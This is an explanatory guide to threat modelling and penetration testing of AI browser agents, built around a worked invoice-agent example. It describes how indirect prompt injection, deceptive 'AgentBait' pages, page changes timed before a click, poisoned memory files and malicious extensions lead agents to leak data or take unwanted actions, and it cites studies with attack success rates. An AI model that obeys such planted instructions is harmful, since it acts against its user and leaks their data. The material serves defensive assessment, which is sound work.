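# Threat modelling and penetration testing of browser agents before deployment

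## What a browser agent is and why it is tested before use

A browser agent is an AI system that operates a web browser for a person. It reads pages, clicks, types and moves between sites until it has finished a task, such as booking a table or filling in a registration form. The large AI companies now sell such agents to consumers. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI let its Chrome extension send messages, fill in forms and download files in tabs the user already has open. In December Google extended Chrome's own agent, auto browse, to a cheaper subscription in the United States and India. *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) reported that a Google vice president had used it to complete a school-lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter.

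An agent that can submit forms can make mistakes with the user's full authority, such as submitting the wrong form. An organisation therefore has reason to work out what could go wrong (threat modelling) and then have someone try to make it go wrong (penetration testing) before it turns the agent on for staff or customers. Both require knowing how the agent works.

### The loop

A language model takes in text and images and produces text. It has no mouse and no browser. The software around it, called the harness, feeds it pages, offers it tools and carries out its actions. A task such as "register me for this conference" then runs roughly like this:

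1. The user types the request.
2. The harness captures the current page and sends it to the model, along with the request and a record of the steps so far. The page may go in as a picture or as text. In Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, it is a screenshot. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a similar guide from the company that makes the Claude models, it can be a text list in which each link, button and box carries a reference number.
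3. The model returns a proposed action, such as clicking the button marked "Register" or typing a name into the second box.
4. The harness carries the action out, or declines to. Google's model can attach a safety label to its proposal, and where the label is "requires confirmation" the developer's code must ask the user before it goes ahead.
5. The harness captures the page that results and sends it back. Google has developers return a new screenshot and the current address. The cycle repeats until the model answers in words and proposes no further action.

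*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, a 2025 Microsoft study by Jones, Severi and colleagues, describes the same cycle for the wider class of agents that operate whole desktops.

Two features of the loop matter for everything that follows. The model only proposes and the harness acts, so a hard limit in the harness still holds when the model has gone wrong. And new page content enters the model on every turn. A task that crosses twelve pages gives twelve sets of strangers a chance to put text in front of it. (There is also a smaller problem of timing. The model works from a snapshot, and Jones and colleagues point out that the page can change between the snapshot and the click.)

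### Whose machine and whose accounts

Where the browser runs and whose logins it holds are better guides to a browser agent's risk than its product name, because one company may sell several kinds of browser agent under nearly the same name.

Some agents are built into the user's browser. One of these, auto browse, can reach the same sites as the user, including those where the user has signed in, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. A browser extension has much the same reach once the user adds it to an existing browser and grants it permissions. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lists permissions that include reading and changing all the user's data on all websites. Codex, the OpenAI agent that drives the extension, limits this access with its own confirmations and lists of allowed and blocked sites, but Chrome has already granted the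 broader permission. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists Chrome's "debugger" permission as the one that lets Claude click, type and take screenshots.

Other agents work in a remote browser on a computer that the vendor runs. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, that browser keeps its own cookies and does not use the tabs, saved passwords or existing logins on the user's device. This separation weakens as the user signs in to sites inside the remote browser, because those logins persist for later tasks until they expire or the user clears them.

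The last common form is a developer tool. The vendor supplies the model, while the organisation runs the harness in its own application and chooses the machine and the accounts. This form gives the organisation the most control, but also the most opportunities to make mistakes. Anthropic advises developers who use its computer-use tool to isolate the model from sensitive data and actions.

Many products fall between these forms. The desktop apps for ChatGPT and Claude now contain browsers that run on the user's machine but start with none of the user's logins. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* directs people to the Chrome extension when a task needs their existing sessions. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes a button that imports saved logins site by site, which can bring the agent's access much closer to the extension's. Banking,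 email and single sign-on sites are unticked by default.

A product can change form during a task. Google's assistant Gemini Spark can start work in the user's local Chrome and, if the user shuts the computer down, may continue in a remote browser. Published descriptions can also conflict. McNeal calls auto browse cloud-based, whereas Google describes an agent with access to the user's local browsing state. Google's page is the better authority, but an assessor should settle the question by checking the configuration the organisation plans to use.

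### Origins, sessions and the rule that agents get around

Browsers identify a website by its origin, which combines the scheme (usually https), host (the site's name) and port (a numbered channel on the server). If any of the three differs, the browser treats the page as belonging to a different site. The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995 according to the University of Washington, stops one website's code from reading another website's data. For example, it stops a malicious page in one tab from reading a bank's page in another.

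The policy matters most on sites where the user is logged in. When someone signs in, the site typically gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. The site treats any request with that cookie as coming from the user. Requests made by an agent in the same browser also carry the cookie, so the agent doesn't need the password.

The same-origin policy restricts only the code of websites, so it does not stop an agent from reading one tab and typing into another, as its user would. The agent's tasks often require this. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients from one site and fills a shopping basket on another. The agent is useful because it can carry data between sites, which browsers have restricted for decades.

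How much of that line is left depends on the product. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. Four of them, when asked about a page, also read content embedded in it from a different origin. They argue that in such a design the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to hostile instructions. They demonstrated cross-origin data theft on one product, ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. For the other three (Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet), they found the preconditions for such theft but no working attack. Their simple attempts failed because the models refused, and they did not try hard to find better ones, so the result is weak evidence of safety. The findings are also becoming dated, as OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working in August 2026 and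 pointed its users to the desktop app and the Chrome extension. The argument about design still applies to any agent that can read one site and write to another.

### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants hostile instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attack is called "indirect" because the attacker never types anything into the user's chat window and only has to get some text onto a page that the agent will visit.

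Suppose a user asks a browser agent to compare three recipes for leek soup. As a joke, one recipe's author has added a line at the foot of the page asking any AI system to mention her cat. The agent returns a comparison of cooking times and ingredients, plus a sentence about the cat that the user did not ask for. This does no harm, but someone with no authority over the agent has changed what it did.

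An instruction to forward confidential email would work by the same mechanism as the cat example. Anthropic used an example of that kind in November 2025 and gave two reasons why browsing makes the problem worse. Every page, embedded document and advertisement could carry such an instruction, and a browser agent can take many actions that an attacker could exploit. Otherwise respectable pages can carry one too, and Parker's list includes user reviews and third-party content on such pages. Users can't count on spotting the text, because all the agents that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested read parts of the page that the user had scrolled out of view, and some read elements that the page hid altogether.

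A language model can't simply ignore such text because it has no separate channels for commands and data. Conventional software can keep the two apart. A well-written program sends a database its query first and the customer's name afterwards, marked as a value, so a name that looks like a command is not run as one. A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of the page as one body of input, and any part of it can affect the output. Pupneja's *Separating Control and Data Planes for Safe Agentic Browsing* describes this as a confusion of the control plane (what the agent may do) with the data plane (what it processes). Developers can label the page as untrusted and train the model to give the label weight, but the label is itself part of the same input.

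Even with better labelling, an agent could not ignore every instruction on a page. To fill in a form, it has to follow instructions such as "Enter the date as day, month, year" and "Select a delivery slot to continue". The model therefore has to judge, case by case, whether an instruction serves what the user wanted, and an attacker can write text that makes this judgement hard.

Training and filtering lower the odds of failure, but vendors do not promise to remove the risk. Parker, writing for Google's Chrome security team, calls the model that plans the agent's actions "inherently vulnerable" because it reads untrusted pages, and Anthropic stated that no browser agent is immune.

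### Why an ordinary web application test is not enough

An ordinary web application test checks for faults in the application's code. The tester sends malformed input, or tries to open one customer's record from another customer's login, and sees whether the server refuses. An organisation that deploys a browser agent still needs this test for its own sites and any harness it has written, but it can pass and still be exposed to attack.

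A browser agent can approve a fraudulent claim even in an expenses system that has no faults. After reading a hostile page elsewhere, the agent opens the system in a manager's session and approves the claim with the usual button. The server accepts the request because it is valid and comes from a logged-in user. Jones and colleagues note that receiving systems cannot reliably distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, which also makes it hard to reconstruct what happened. The weakness lies in the path from the hostile page through the model to the button, which a test of the expenses system alone does not cover.

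Test results also vary more between runs than they do for conventional software. A missing access check usually fails the same way each time, so one attempt can expose it and one more can confirm the repair, but a model may resist a planted instruction on nine runs and follow it on the tenth. Testers therefore have to repeat their attempts and report attack success rates instead of a simple pass or fail. Jones and colleagues argue that static prompts alone, such as a stock list typed into the chat window, cannot meaningfully probe these agents, and that testers must evaluate the agents as running software among untrusted pages, files and interface elements.

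### From threat model to residual risk

A threat model is a written account of what the organisation wants to protect, from whom, by which routes harm could come, and what it assumes to be safe. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a remote attacker can control web pages, linked files, interface elements and the output of outside tools, but has no access to the agent's platform or the model's weights. The agent runs in a trusted session with the user's login cookies and does not ask the user to sign in again between tasks. The attacker's goals include making unauthorised payments, stealing data and getting past the point where a human should confirm. An organisation whose agent runs in an empty remote browser would need a different threat model. Much of the drafting is deciding how far to trust each part of the system, and Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces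 old vulnerabilities* (2026) divides the system into four trust zones for that purpose.

A benchmark is a fixed set of scenarios that anyone can run against different systems to compare scores. Each scenario is one test case, made of a task, an environment and an attacker's goal. Many well-known agent benchmarks leave out the attacker and measure how often the agent finishes its task in a cooperative environment. Jones and colleagues object that such a score doesn't show how the agent failed, since giving up and submitting a sensitive form by mistake each count as one miss. Security benchmarks include an attacker, but the attacks are fixed in advance. A penetration test is an authorised attempt, within agreed limits, to make a particular system fail as an attacker would, and its testers can change their approach when something doesn't work. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards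 are in place. A safeguard is any measure outside the model's own training that prevents, detects or limits harm.

Each of these informs the next. For example, a company that wants an agent to handle supplier invoices would use its threat model to record the outcome it fears most, a payment to a bank account supplied by an attacker, and the likely routes, such as an invoice file or a supplier's web page. The company can then decide which benchmark results are relevant when it compares products, and which safeguards to put around the one it picks. Penetration testers try to cause the same outcome on the company's actual set-up, using test accounts and dummy money. If they succeed, the company adds a rule that a member of staff must approve any change of bank details, and the testers try again. The company keeps the attacks that worked in a private set of scenarios and reruns them whenever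 the vendor updates the model. The residual risk comes from attacks that still succeed and those the testers had no time to try. It goes to the risk owner, the named person with authority to accept it and answer for it, who might be the finance director. If the risk owner refuses, the agent loses its access to payments, and the team revises the threat model to match.

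## Mapping what the agent can read, change and send

A threat model starts with a diagram of the system that shows what the agent can read, what it can change, where it can send data, and which of those places strangers can reach. Teams that skip the diagram tend to list attacks they have read about, which may have little to do with their own set-up.

### The invoice agent

A hypothetical wholesaler wants a browser agent to handle its supplier invoices. The invoices arrive by email, most as attached PDFs and a few as links to a supplier's billing site. A clerk now opens each one in a web mailbox and copies the supplier's name, invoice number, amount and due date into a web accounting system, where the entry becomes a bill to pay. The agent would take over the copying, but the clerk would still send the payments once a week.

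The company's first plan is to install the agent as an extension in the clerk's usual browser, which is the quickest way to start. The agent would then use the clerk's own logins. The accounting login would allow it to change suppliers' bank details and send payments as well as enter bills. The browser is also signed in to the HR portal, the company's shared files and the clerk's personal shopping account.

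### Four lists to make first

The map starts with four lists: the agent's tools, the accounts it can act in, the data it can reach and the places it can send data to. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also starts with an inventory, and asks organisations to record which users run agents and what those agents have authority over.

A tool is an operation the harness offers to the model, and a browser agent can have dozens. The simulated browser in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform for testing attacks on agents, has 27 tools in seven groups, including some that manage saved passwords and credit cards. The invoice agent doesn't need those, but they go on the list if the product includes them.

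Each tool on the list then needs a note of the worst it can do. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts sixteen tools from Playwright, a widely used browser-control kit, by whether each can send data out and whether it can do something consequential in the user's account. Taking a snapshot of the page does neither. Filling in a form without submitting it can send data, because the text reaches the page straight away. Clicking can do both. A click may follow a link or delete an account, and the harness can't reliably tell which beforehand. The note for "click" should therefore describe the most harmful button the agent can reach, which for the invoice agent is the one that sends a payment.

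The W3C, which publishes technical standards for the web, has a threat model of the browser that works as a template for mapping accounts and data. It has four data stores: one for the user's profile (including browsing history and saved passwords), one for permissions, one for cookies and cached pages, and one for data that sites keep in the browser. It also covers what the browser can reach outside itself, such as files, the clipboard and the private network, which in an office might include an internal wiki or a printer's settings page.

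The W3C describes the system in a simpler version, with two processes and six flows, and a fuller one, with five processes and ten flows. The simpler version is the better place to start. Neither includes a language model, so the assessor has to add the model, its conversation and the harness.

The list of destinations should include every site where the agent can type, every web address it can open and every person it can email. Opening a web address counts as sending because the address can carry data to whoever runs the site.

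### Trail of Bits' four zones

Trail of Bits, a security firm, published its model in January 2026 after assessing several agentic browsers. Under the company's first plan, its four trust zones look like this for the invoice agent:

| Zone | What it holds for the invoice agent | Who can put content there |
|---|---|---|
| Chat context | The clerk's request, the steps so far and the text of every page the agent has read | The clerk, and the author of anything the agent reads |
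| Third-party servers | The model provider's computers, which receive the chat context | The provider |
| Browsing origins | The mailbox, accounting system, HR portal, shared files and shopping account | Staff and the sites' operators; in the mailbox, anyone who has the address |
| External network | Suppliers' sites, search engines and the rest of the web | Anyone |

The mailbox is hard to classify because it is a single origin that the clerk has good reason to trust, but any stranger can put text in it. Trail of Bits exploited the same weakness on Instagram, where a hostile direct message led an agent to leak contact names or snippets of messages from the recipient's account. An assessor should therefore trust the contents of an email no more than a page on the open web, whatever site displays the email.

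Every tool moves data between zones. Trail of Bits sorts the flows that an attacker can exploit into four classes, which it calls violations:

- INJECTION brings outside content into the chat context. Any tool that opens a web page or an attachment allows it. When the agent reads an invoice, the supplier's text joins the clerk's request.
- CTX_IN, short for "context in", brings private data into the chat context from the user's sites or browser. The data might be a bank balance or an excerpt of the browsing history. If another company hosts the model, the data goes on to that company's servers.
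- REV_CTX_IN, or "reverse context in", runs the other way. The agent uses what is in the chat context to change something in a browsing origin, for example by signing in to a site or entering a bill.
- CTX_OUT, or "context out", takes data from the chat context to the external network. Any tool that can make a web request allows it. So do tools that only click on pages or edit them, because a click can set off a request.

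"Violation" is slightly misleading, because the invoice agent needs the first three flows to do its job. They become dangerous when an attacker controls what passes along them, and the harm depends on which ones the attacker can combine.

INJECTION alone is enough to produce false output. Trail of Bits planted text on a code-sharing site and in a PDF, and got an agent to tell its user that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Text planted in an invoice could likewise lead the agent to tell the clerk that a bill is already paid.

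INJECTION combined with CTX_OUT lets an attacker plant text that gets the agent to send part of the conversation to a place the attacker can watch. The damage depends on what the clerk has typed and what the agent has read so far.

An agent that has CTX_IN as well as those two can leak account data. It first fetches something from a site where the user is signed in, and the site returns the data because the request carries the user's cookies. Under the wholesaler's first plan, a hostile invoice could make the agent leak salaries from the HR portal, even though the portal has nothing to do with invoices.

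The INJECTION and REV_CTX_IN flows together can cause session confusion. Trail of Bits built a page that got an agent to sign the user in to an attacker's account without telling the user. A user who believes the account is their own may enter private information. The team also used these two flows to fill a user's browsing history with sites the user had never chosen to visit. In the wholesaler's case, an attacker could use these two flows alone to create a false bill or change a bank account number.

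Trail of Bits does not name the products it tested or give success rates. Its demonstrations are a good reason to include each combination on the drawing, but they can't help a buyer choose between products.

### Finding out which flows a product has

A vendor's documentation may not mention every flow, so an assessor has to test for some of them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found an easy way to do this. They built small web pages on two domains, with different facts about a woman called Alice on each page. One page said she liked cats, and a page embedded in it said she liked horses. They then asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the embedded page. They tested seven products: Brave's Leo, ChatGPT Atlas (with and without its agent mode), Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI mode and Perplexity's Comet.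 They recorded a behaviour as present if they saw it once. If an agent did not show it, they tried at least three more times in fresh chats.

All the products could read pages as the signed-in user sees them, although Atlas's agent mode did so only after the user chose a logged-in setting. They differed on almost everything else. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome also read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome could run its own code inside a page, which none of the others did. Copilot read several open tabs without asking but did not seem to detect embedded pages. When asked near the end of the experiments what it knew about Alice, Comet listed seven animals from past conversations and pages.

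The attack on Atlas in agent mode used a hostile page that embedded another site's page. When the user asked for a summary, the agent copied content from the embedded page into a form that went to the attacker. The researchers also reversed the attack, so that the embedded page stole from the page around it. This version is more worrying because sites that hold secrets generally prevent other sites from embedding them with the user's login intact, but they may still embed other people's content, such as advertisements.

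All of this depends on a successful injection. To test whether the agents would follow a page's instructions, the researchers played an unusually cooperative user and asked each agent to do whatever the page specified. Atlas in agent mode complied. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet refused, although they met the other preconditions of being able to read embedded pages and type into pages. The Atlas attack used a simplified injection, and OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end one.

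The study also shows why an assessor should record what blocks a flow. Firefox's agent did not read embedded pages because the browser sent it only the outer page's text, and only when the user pressed a button to summarise the page. Comet's model declined to follow a page's instructions, although it had the means to do so. The drawing should therefore omit Firefox's flow but include Comet's, perhaps as a dotted line. It also needs a date, because updates can change what an agent can do. Chrome with Gemini could not type into pages when the experiments began, but gained that ability in an update in late January 2026.

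### SOPBench

In June 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues tried harder to get past the refusals. Their paper, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, introduced SOPBench, a benchmark of leaks from one website to another. In its main test, the agent does an ordinary task on a page that holds the user's private data, such as a bank account, an inbox or an HR portal, and then another on a page where an attacker has planted an instruction to reveal that data. The test combines ten kinds of private page with five kinds of receiving page (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms), for 50 pairs. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the targeted data into the second page, so partial leaks don't count.

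The team tested five browsers. The three open-source ones (VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS) had 100 runs per pair. Comet and Atlas had only three runs per pair, because the researchers had to operate them by hand.

Using instructions that the researchers wrote themselves, BrowserOS, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, leaked HR data to Reddit in 3% of runs and most kinds of data to Google Forms in every run. When the researchers had another model refine the instructions over repeated attempts, the rate for HR data sent to Reddit rose to 49%. Most of the test pages were synthetic. Saved copies of real pages, which the researchers tried only on BrowserOS, gave leak rates between 40% and 100%.

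Atlas leaked in 99 of its 150 runs, and Comet, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 92 of 150. Three runs each are too few to judge any one pair, but the totals are high enough to matter. They also make Comet's refusals in the Washington study less reassuring, because Comet had the flows and hand-written text was enough to exploit them.

Some leaks happened without an attacker. The team embedded a page of private data in another site's page and asked BrowserOS to write a summary of everything on the page in a text box. BrowserOS put private data from the embedded page in the box in every run. The team saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other with nothing planted on either.

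SOPBench tells the wholesaler less than its numbers suggest, because it counts only leaks between sites. As Zverev and colleagues point out, it leaves out leaks within one site and attacks that make the agent take a harmful action, such as entering a false bill. In one of their own tests, a hostile message on a simulated social network led to the agent copying the user's private recovery email address into the user's public profile on the same network. A defence that checked only for flows between sites let this through in all 25 runs. (The test assumed that the model would obey the message, so it measured the defence and not the model.)

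Some data flows between sites are legitimate. Of the 56 ordinary tasks in the same researchers' benchmark, 22 require one. The invoice job also requires one, from the mailbox to the accounting system. A strict same-origin rule for agents, such as the one Trail of Bits proposes, would block that flow.

### Which flows the invoice agent can do without

The Cloud Security Alliance advises organisations to assume that an attacker will take over the agent, to work out the worst that could follow, and to remove any authority the agent does not need. For each flow in the wholesaler's first plan, that means asking whether the clerk's invoices would still get entered without it.

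| Flow | Class | Does the job need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice emails and PDFs into the chat | INJECTION and CTX_IN | Yes |
| Suppliers' billing sites into the chat | INJECTION | Only for invoices that arrive as links |
| The clerk's other emails into the chat | INJECTION and CTX_IN | No |
| HR portal, shared files and shopping account into the chat | CTX_IN | No |
| Chat to the model provider | CTX_IN, continued | Yes, unless the company runs its own model |
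| New draft bills into the accounting system | REV_CTX_IN | Yes |
| Changed bank details and payments | REV_CTX_IN | No |
| Outgoing email | CTX_OUT | No |
| Web searches and visits to other sites | INJECTION and CTX_OUT | No, apart from the billing sites |

The wholesaler can remove more than half of these by giving the agent a separate browser profile that is signed in to only two sites. One would be a mailbox that receives only invoices and can't send, and the other an accounting login that can only create draft bills. The Alliance recommends keeping email out of agents' profiles altogether. This agent needs email to read invoices, but a dedicated mailbox comes close to meeting that recommendation. The drawback is that the clerk would have to go back to entering the few invoices that arrive as links.

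After these cuts, a hostile invoice can no longer expose salaries, because the agent's browser has no session in the HR portal. Leaking the chat is also much harder, because the agent can't send email or open outside addresses. The assessor should still check whether the accounting system emails suppliers, since an entry the agent makes there might trigger a message.

No cut removes INJECTION or REV_CTX_IN, because the agent's job is to read suppliers' text and write bills. A false draft bill therefore remains possible under any version of the plan. An attacker could cause one without planting an instruction, by sending a convincing forged invoice that the agent would copy faithfully.

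### What maps tend to leave out

Memory is easy to miss because a user may never see it on screen, and a product can have more than one memory store. According to OpenAI's *Web browsing settings on ChatGPT Atlas*, the browser memories in Atlas were separate from ChatGPT's memories, so an assessor had to find both. Trail of Bits counts conversation history and local state as part of the chat context, which works well for a single session. TROOPERS's *Every Component Passed Review*, the slides of a 2026 talk at a security conference, puts memory in a separate zone. This is better for an agent that works for months, because bad data can enter in one session and cause harm in another.

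The agent's memory can carry false information into a later task without any injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe an agent that reads a phishing page with a false phone number for the user's bank. Weeks later the user asks for the bank's number, and the agent, which no longer connects the number with the suspicious page, may supply the false one. In the same way, an account number from an invoice that the wholesaler's clerk rejected in March could appear on a draft bill in June. If the agent doesn't need to remember anything between invoices, the company can switch memory off and remove the memory store from the map.

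Browsing history belongs on the map both as data the agent can read and as data it can change. Reading the history brings private data into the chat, and if the agent's own visits are saved there, they alter a record that the user or an employer may later rely on.

Web search sends data as well as reading it, because the query goes to the search engine. The results contain text written by strangers and may also reveal something about the user. Trail of Bits got an agent to work out a user's location from personalised search results and then leak it, although the user had never typed it into the chat.

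With a hosted model, the text of the pages the agent works on goes to the model provider's servers even in normal operation. Many people overlook this because the agent seems to run inside the browser window. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy* described an option for some Mac users to summarise pages on their own device without sending the contents to OpenAI's servers, which implies that the contents were otherwise sent there. The wholesaler's invoices contain its suppliers' bank details, so the wholesaler should find out how long the provider keeps them and whether its contracts with the suppliers allow it to share them.

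Companies can also map controls that don't apply to the agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* warned that workspace controls did not automatically extend to the Atlas browser unless the page listed them. An administrator who has already set rules for a company's ChatGPT accounts might assume they cover Atlas too. The map should therefore include evidence that each control applies to the product being tested.

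The hardest flow to draw is one in which the agent reveals private information through its choices, without copying any text. *AgentTell* (2026) tested agents that read something private on one site and then made choices on a second. Agents that had read which organisation the user belonged to picked the matching option on the second site in 90.3% of sessions, even though the user had asked them to keep the affiliation private and the site offered options that would have done so. The second site could infer the affiliation from the clicks. This matters little for the invoice agent, since the accounting system is meant to receive the contents of the invoices. It would matter more if the wholesaler later had the agent read its budget and then shop around among suppliers, who could learn from the agent's choices how much the company was prepared to pay.

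## Listing the attackers and the failures that need no attacker

The trust zones on the map show where outsiders can reach an agent. The assessor next works out who those outsiders are, what each could gain, and what could go wrong even if none of them attacks. Sorting attackers by what they can put in front of the agent is more useful than sorting them by skill or motive, because the assessor can check it against the map. If the agent never opens a page with advertisements, advertisers can be left off the list.

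| Attacker | What they control | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of a site the agent visits | Everything on the page, including when it changes | Personal details, card numbers, data from other sites |
| Other users of a trusted site | Posts, comments, reviews and messages | Data from the reader's account, or actions in the reader's name |
| Advertisers | A box on someone else's page | Unwanted clicks, and visits to a site of their own |
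| Senders of email and files | The message and its attachments | The contents of the mailbox or, with the invoice agent, a false bill |
| Maker of a malicious extension | Code running inside the user's browser | Control of the agent, and sometimes the user's files |
| The agent's own user | The request, the settings and the approvals | Actions that the organisation forbids, with the agent to blame |

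One person can appear in several rows. A dishonest supplier could email the wholesaler an invoice and also run the billing site that the invoice links to.

### Deceptive pages

The operator of a site has the most control over what the agent sees. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025), by the browser maker Brave, described one injection that reached Perplexity's Comet through screenshots and another that reached the Fellou browser as it navigated to a website. What the operator gains can also extend beyond the site. Lee, Keum and colleagues argue in *Site Isolation is Dead* that agents get around the same-origin policy and site isolation, the browser's practice of rendering pages from different sites in separate processes.

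An operator may not need to plant any instructions for an AI. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, studied pages that deceive agents the way a con artist deceives people, a type of attack they call AgentBait. In one example, a user asks an agent to complete a customer survey. The page offers a prize draw and asks for a bank card number, and the agent fills it in. A filter that looks for commands addressed to an AI would find none, because the page contains only a form that requests information it shouldn't.

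The researchers combined five kinds of persuasion with four harmful goals. The kinds of persuasion were a trusted name, urgency, a claim that most people had already complied, a reward, and an extra step made to look like part of the task. The goals were to get the agent to grant a permission, download something malicious, disclose personal details, or disclose more sensitive details such as a card or identity number.

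They then varied each of the 20 combinations in two ways. The page's claim could contradict something the agent already knew, such as a bank's real web address, or merely be impossible to verify. The harmful step could conflict with the user's task, seem to fit it, or be exactly what the user had asked for. That gives six versions, but the researchers dropped the one in which the claim was impossible to verify and the user had asked for the step, since nobody is deceived in that case. The other five versions of each combination made 100 test tasks in total, set in everyday situations such as shopping and applying for jobs.

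Cases in which the harmful step seems to fit the task deserve the most attention in a threat model. An agent that refuses anything unrelated to its task would refuse a download during a search for travel tips, but it could easily miss a request for a card number on a survey, because filling in the survey is the task. The same problem would arise if a supplier's billing site prompted the invoice agent to "confirm" the wholesaler's bank details before showing an invoice.

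Across five open-source agent frameworks, the attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average, and more than 80% of the time when the page forged a trusted identity. All five frameworks ran GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on their default settings, so these rates are a poor guide to how current products would perform, though the classification is less dated. Newer evidence shows that misleading pages can also fool commercial browsers. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that an attack called BioShocking worked on several, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet.

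### Pages that change before the click

An attacker can also exploit the delay between an agent's snapshot and its click. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this as what programmers call a "time of check to time of use" flaw. It defines the flaw as a page change between the agent's check and its action that makes the same action refer to a different button or value from the one the agent intended.

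Their example comes from the Forbes homepage and involves no malice. The agent decides to click on something to continue reading, but an advertisement appears over part of that area before it clicks. The click then opens the advertiser's page. A person would probably have noticed the advertisement and moved the mouse.

A hostile site could time such a change on purpose, and the researchers describe three sorts of change it could use:

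- Moving or covering a button can turn a harmless click into an unwanted one. This is the clearest danger for agents that click at a position on the screen, but agents that pick out a button by its label or number can also go wrong.
- Changing a value can defeat a limit that the user has set. If the user said to buy only below a certain price, the agent may check the price, find it acceptable, and confirm the order after the price has gone up.
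- Letting something expire, such as a one-time code, can trap the agent in a series of failed attempts or lock the user out.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on a mixture of artificial and real pages and found the weakness widespread. The weakness matters for threat modelling because it arises when the page contains no planted instructions and the model makes a sensible choice, so training the model to resist such instructions doesn't help.

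For advertisers, this is probably the easiest of the published routes, since it works without deceiving the model. An advertiser can also deceive the agent, and Wu and colleagues list a compromised advertisement or widget as one way to put bait on an honest site. The invoice agent would see few advertisements, but bad timing could still make it open the wrong bill. If a colleague adds a bill while the agent is choosing one from a list, the rows may move down before the agent clicks.

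### Posts, emails and files from strangers

In August 2025, Brave's security team disclosed an attack similar to the Instagram message that made an agent leak its user's contacts. Text planted on Reddit could make Comet extract an email address and a one-time passcode (The Hacker News, 2026). Such a passcode is meant to prove that the person signing in owns the account, so a single post could lead to a serious theft.

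A year later, other products still had the problem. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* summarises research presented in August 2026 at Black Hat USA, a security conference. In separate demonstrations, a social media comment redirected ChatGPT Atlas and an email redirected Claude in Chrome. The agents could then expose data or take actions in services where the user was signed in, and approval prompts did not reliably stop every attack. PointGuard AI sells security products, so it has an interest in the subject, but its summary states that the research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

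An attacker who emails the wholesaler's invoice address can choose the victim and the day, and can guess what the agent's job is, whereas one who runs a website has to wait for an agent to visit and may never know which company it works for. The email attacker can also easily send many versions and see which ones produce a payment.

### Instructions that stay in memory

An agent's memory can carry planted instructions into later tasks, as well as false phone numbers and account numbers.

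In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested what happens once a hostile instruction is already in the files where an agent keeps its notes and rules. They used two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with two models each. They planted the instructions themselves, after simple attempts to get the agents to write outside text into their memory files had failed. That failure is mildly reassuring, but an instruction can also arrive when a user copies someone else's settings from the internet.

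Each planted rule was meant to make the model expose a private login key, install a software package with known flaws, or recommend a certain credit card. In ten runs of a single session, Claude Opus 4.7 never exposed the key or recommended the card, but it installed the package nine times. GPT-5.5 also never exposed the key, but it installed the package eight times and recommended the card every time. Ten runs are too few for exact rates, and each goal used a different file, so the goals are hard to compare. Still, a model's refusal of an obviously harmful rule clearly does not predict how it will respond to one that looks like a normal preference.

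A model can refuse a planted rule and still leave it in place. In a test with repeated sessions, Opus 4.7 refused to expose the key every time, but the instruction was still in the file at the end of all ten runs. In the credit card test, the model pointed out the planted rule and asked whether the user wanted to delete it, which doesn't help if nobody answers. A weaker model might then read the same file. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed the key instruction in six of ten first sessions and in all ten later ones. The researchers attribute this to an example that the first session had left in the project, which made the later request look normal.

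These were coding agents with text files for memory, and a browser agent's memory may work differently. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark from November, traces an instruction through three stages that apply to any product: the agent encounters it, may retain it, and may let it alter later decisions. An assessor can ask about each stage separately. A product that never writes web content to memory fails at none of them, but if a product stores everything, its only remaining defence is the model's scepticism later.

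### Extensions and ordinary software flaws

The maker of a malicious extension does not need to persuade the model, because the extension already runs inside the browser and may be able to give the agent commands. In September 2026 the security firm Forever Security published a set of such attacks, called BragJack. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that an extension could make the agent act for the attacker on Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. On Chrome itself, the extension could not control an agent, but it could read files on the computer and switch on the camera and microphone. Comet was the worst affected, because the extension could both control its agent and read local files.

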